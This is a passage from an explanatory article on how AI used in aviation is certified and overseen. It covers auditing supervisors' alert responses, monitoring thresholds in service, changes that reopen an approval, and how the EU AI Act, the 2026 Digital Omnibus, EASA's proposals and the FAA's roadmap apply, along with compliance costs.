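Pilots have reason to be wary of such access. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that companies should use pilots' operational data only with their collective consent, and never to punish them. The operator should include the auditor in that agreement from the start. An auditor can check response times without names, but each supervisor needs a consistent code so that the auditor can spot the one in 30 who misses more than the rest.

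Applicants are likely to use AI to sort the records, and its output also needs checking. EASA holds that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does if people rely on the output without that check. If a language model labels 50,000 alerts as "handled" or "missed" and the company calculates its miss rate from those labels, the auditor should treat the model as part of the evidence and check its labels against a random sample labelled by hand.

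### Monitoring in service

An approval is based on the people, software and routes that existed when the company ran its trials. Lanzi and colleagues argue that certification of highly automated systems must become a continuous process instead of a single event. EASA's proposed rules would move certification in that direction. The agency told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

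An indicator is only useful with a limit that triggers action. Suppose the approval rests on a miss rate of 10%, and the company gives its supervisors a total of 40 unannounced tests a month, so it expects about four misses. If it investigates whenever there are nine or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in five years. But if the miss rate doubles to 20%, nine or more misses will occur in only 41% of months, so the company will take two and a half months on average to notice. With a lower limit, it would notice sooner but have more false alarms.

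Some changes should reopen the case at once, though rarely all of it:

| Change | Evidence the company has to renew | Evidence that usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the detector | Trace table, detector tests, supervisors' ability to predict its mistakes | Link delays |
| Six aircraft per supervisor instead of four | Response times, intervention tests, storms that affect every aircraft | Detector tests |
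| Busier or unfamiliar airspace | Time available, link coverage, images of the new landing sites | Design of the ground station |
| Supervisors without a pilot's licence | Everything measured in people | Detector tests and recorder capacity |
| New alert display | Response times and the reconstruction test | Detector's training data |

Changes to the number of aircraft per supervisor are the easiest to overlook because they do not alter the software. In sectors where the EU's AI Act applies directly, systems already on the market get a grace period that ends if the AI system's design changes significantly. Going from four aircraft per supervisor to six would not change the design. The approval should therefore limit the number of aircraft per supervisor, just as it states a maximum weight.

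Small changes can also add up. If each of ten software updates raises the miss rate by 5%, each increase may look insignificant, but together they raise it by 63%. The company should compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the authority approved.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Together, the two articles come fairly close to pairing traceability with control, but neither sets a measurable level of what it requires.

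The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that, for products on a list that includes civil aviation, only the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and a few technical provisions apply. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so a manufacturer cannot learn from Article 14 alone what its supervisors must be able to do and has to wait for the aviation rules.

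Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed this arrangement in three ways.

Article 108 originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). These articles concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The change matters for human control, even though the EU calls it a technical correction. Operating rules determine, for example, whether an airliner may fly with one pilot at the controls.

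The Omnibus also redefines "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency does not count as having a safety purpose. A landing-site detector that its manufacturer calls an "assistant" would still qualify, because its failure could kill someone.

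The Omnibus postpones the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have linked the timing to the availability of standards and other support. The new date matters less in aviation than elsewhere because aircraft makers will not have to comply with the detailed requirements until those requirements become part of aviation law.

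### EASA's first proposal and the second

NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, is the first step towards those aviation rules. (An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft that EASA puts out for comment.) It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI that do not depend on the technology or the branch of aviation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules, summarises its scope. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and sorts hazards into five classes, each with an effect on how rigorous the assurance must be. It excludes

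- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in operation
- hybrid AI, which combines several techniques, where it has a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check.

EASA told Halldale that it had set such limits so that innovation could develop within manageable boundaries. This is reasonable for a first set of rules, but it excludes many of the aircraft that raise the hardest questions about control. For example, the proposal would cover the cargo fleet's landing function only while the link works, because the function moves to Level 3B when the link fails. The company would have to agree on special conditions with EASA for the rest.

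The comment period ended on 10 February 2026. A second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to existing law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, drone operations, air taxis and pilot licences. Until it does so, no rule requires applicants to follow the general specifications.

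EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. It did not appear in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, a list with entries up to late April, and the agency's September paper still mentioned only the first proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported, also in September, that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain. The resulting rules will not be binding until the Commission adopts them, so an applicant in December 2026 still has to work from guidance and case-by-case conditions.

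### The FAA's roadmap

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for aviation. In 2024 the FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out principles and planned work but no requirements. The agency intends to work within existing aviation rules, rely on industry standards and start with low-risk uses. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation and needs a different kind of assurance.

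The FAA and EASA agree on much of the engineering. Both want to begin with fixed models and to demand more evidence where more is at stake. The FAA calls this the safety continuum, under which an airliner has to meet stricter standards than a small private aeroplane. The agencies differ mainly in where they address human control and record-keeping. EASA starts from a law that requires oversight and logs for high-risk AI, and builds both into its specifications. The FAA's roadmap covers whether the AI is safe, while its separate framework on automation covers what the pilot has to do.

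An applicant in the United States therefore has more freedom to propose its own evidence but less certainty that the FAA will accept it. A single assurance case could serve both the FAA and EASA if it keeps the evidence about people separate from the evidence about the model. The agencies are also trying to align their approaches, and in June 2026 they announced regular leadership reviews to track progress on certification pathways, flight-deck automation and data sharing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

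### Is all this evidence too expensive?

Companies across many sectors told the European Commission that complying with the AI Act would cost too much, partly because the standards they needed were late. The Commission estimated that its original Omnibus proposal could save about €300–430 million. In aviation, 120magl lists the initial cost of compliance and the immaturity of assurance methods among the challenges of EASA's proposal. Immature methods make the cost problem worse, because a company may pay for evidence that the authority later considers unsuitable.

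In its September paper, EASA replies that the effort should be proportionate to both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. The agency says its first proposal also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (quoted in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). A tool that suggests maintenance dates to an engineer who checks each one would need far less evidence than a detector that lands an aeroplane by itself.

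This is a good answer to the complaint that the rules treat every use of AI as dangerous, but a weaker one for small companies, because the evidence required depends on the risk and not on the size of the fleet. If 3,000 supervisor trials take 20 minutes each and cost €500 an hour to run, the total is €500,000. That is €500 per aircraft for a manufacturer that sells 1,000 aeroplanes, and almost €42,000 per aircraft for the cargo company, which has twelve.

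There are two fair ways to reduce that cost. One is to claim a lower reliability for the supervisor. If the company adds an automatic safeguard and needs a miss rate of only one in 100, about 300 trials are enough, and the cost falls to €50,000. The company must then also pay for evidence about the safeguard, but testing a machine thousands of times is much cheaper than testing people that often. The other way is to share the trials. The manufacturer could run the large trial once for everyone who uses its ground station, and each operator could add a few dozen trials with its own supervisors, routes and shifts. Authorities should accept the shared evidence only if the operator keeps to the conditions of the original trial, including the number of aircraft per supervisor.
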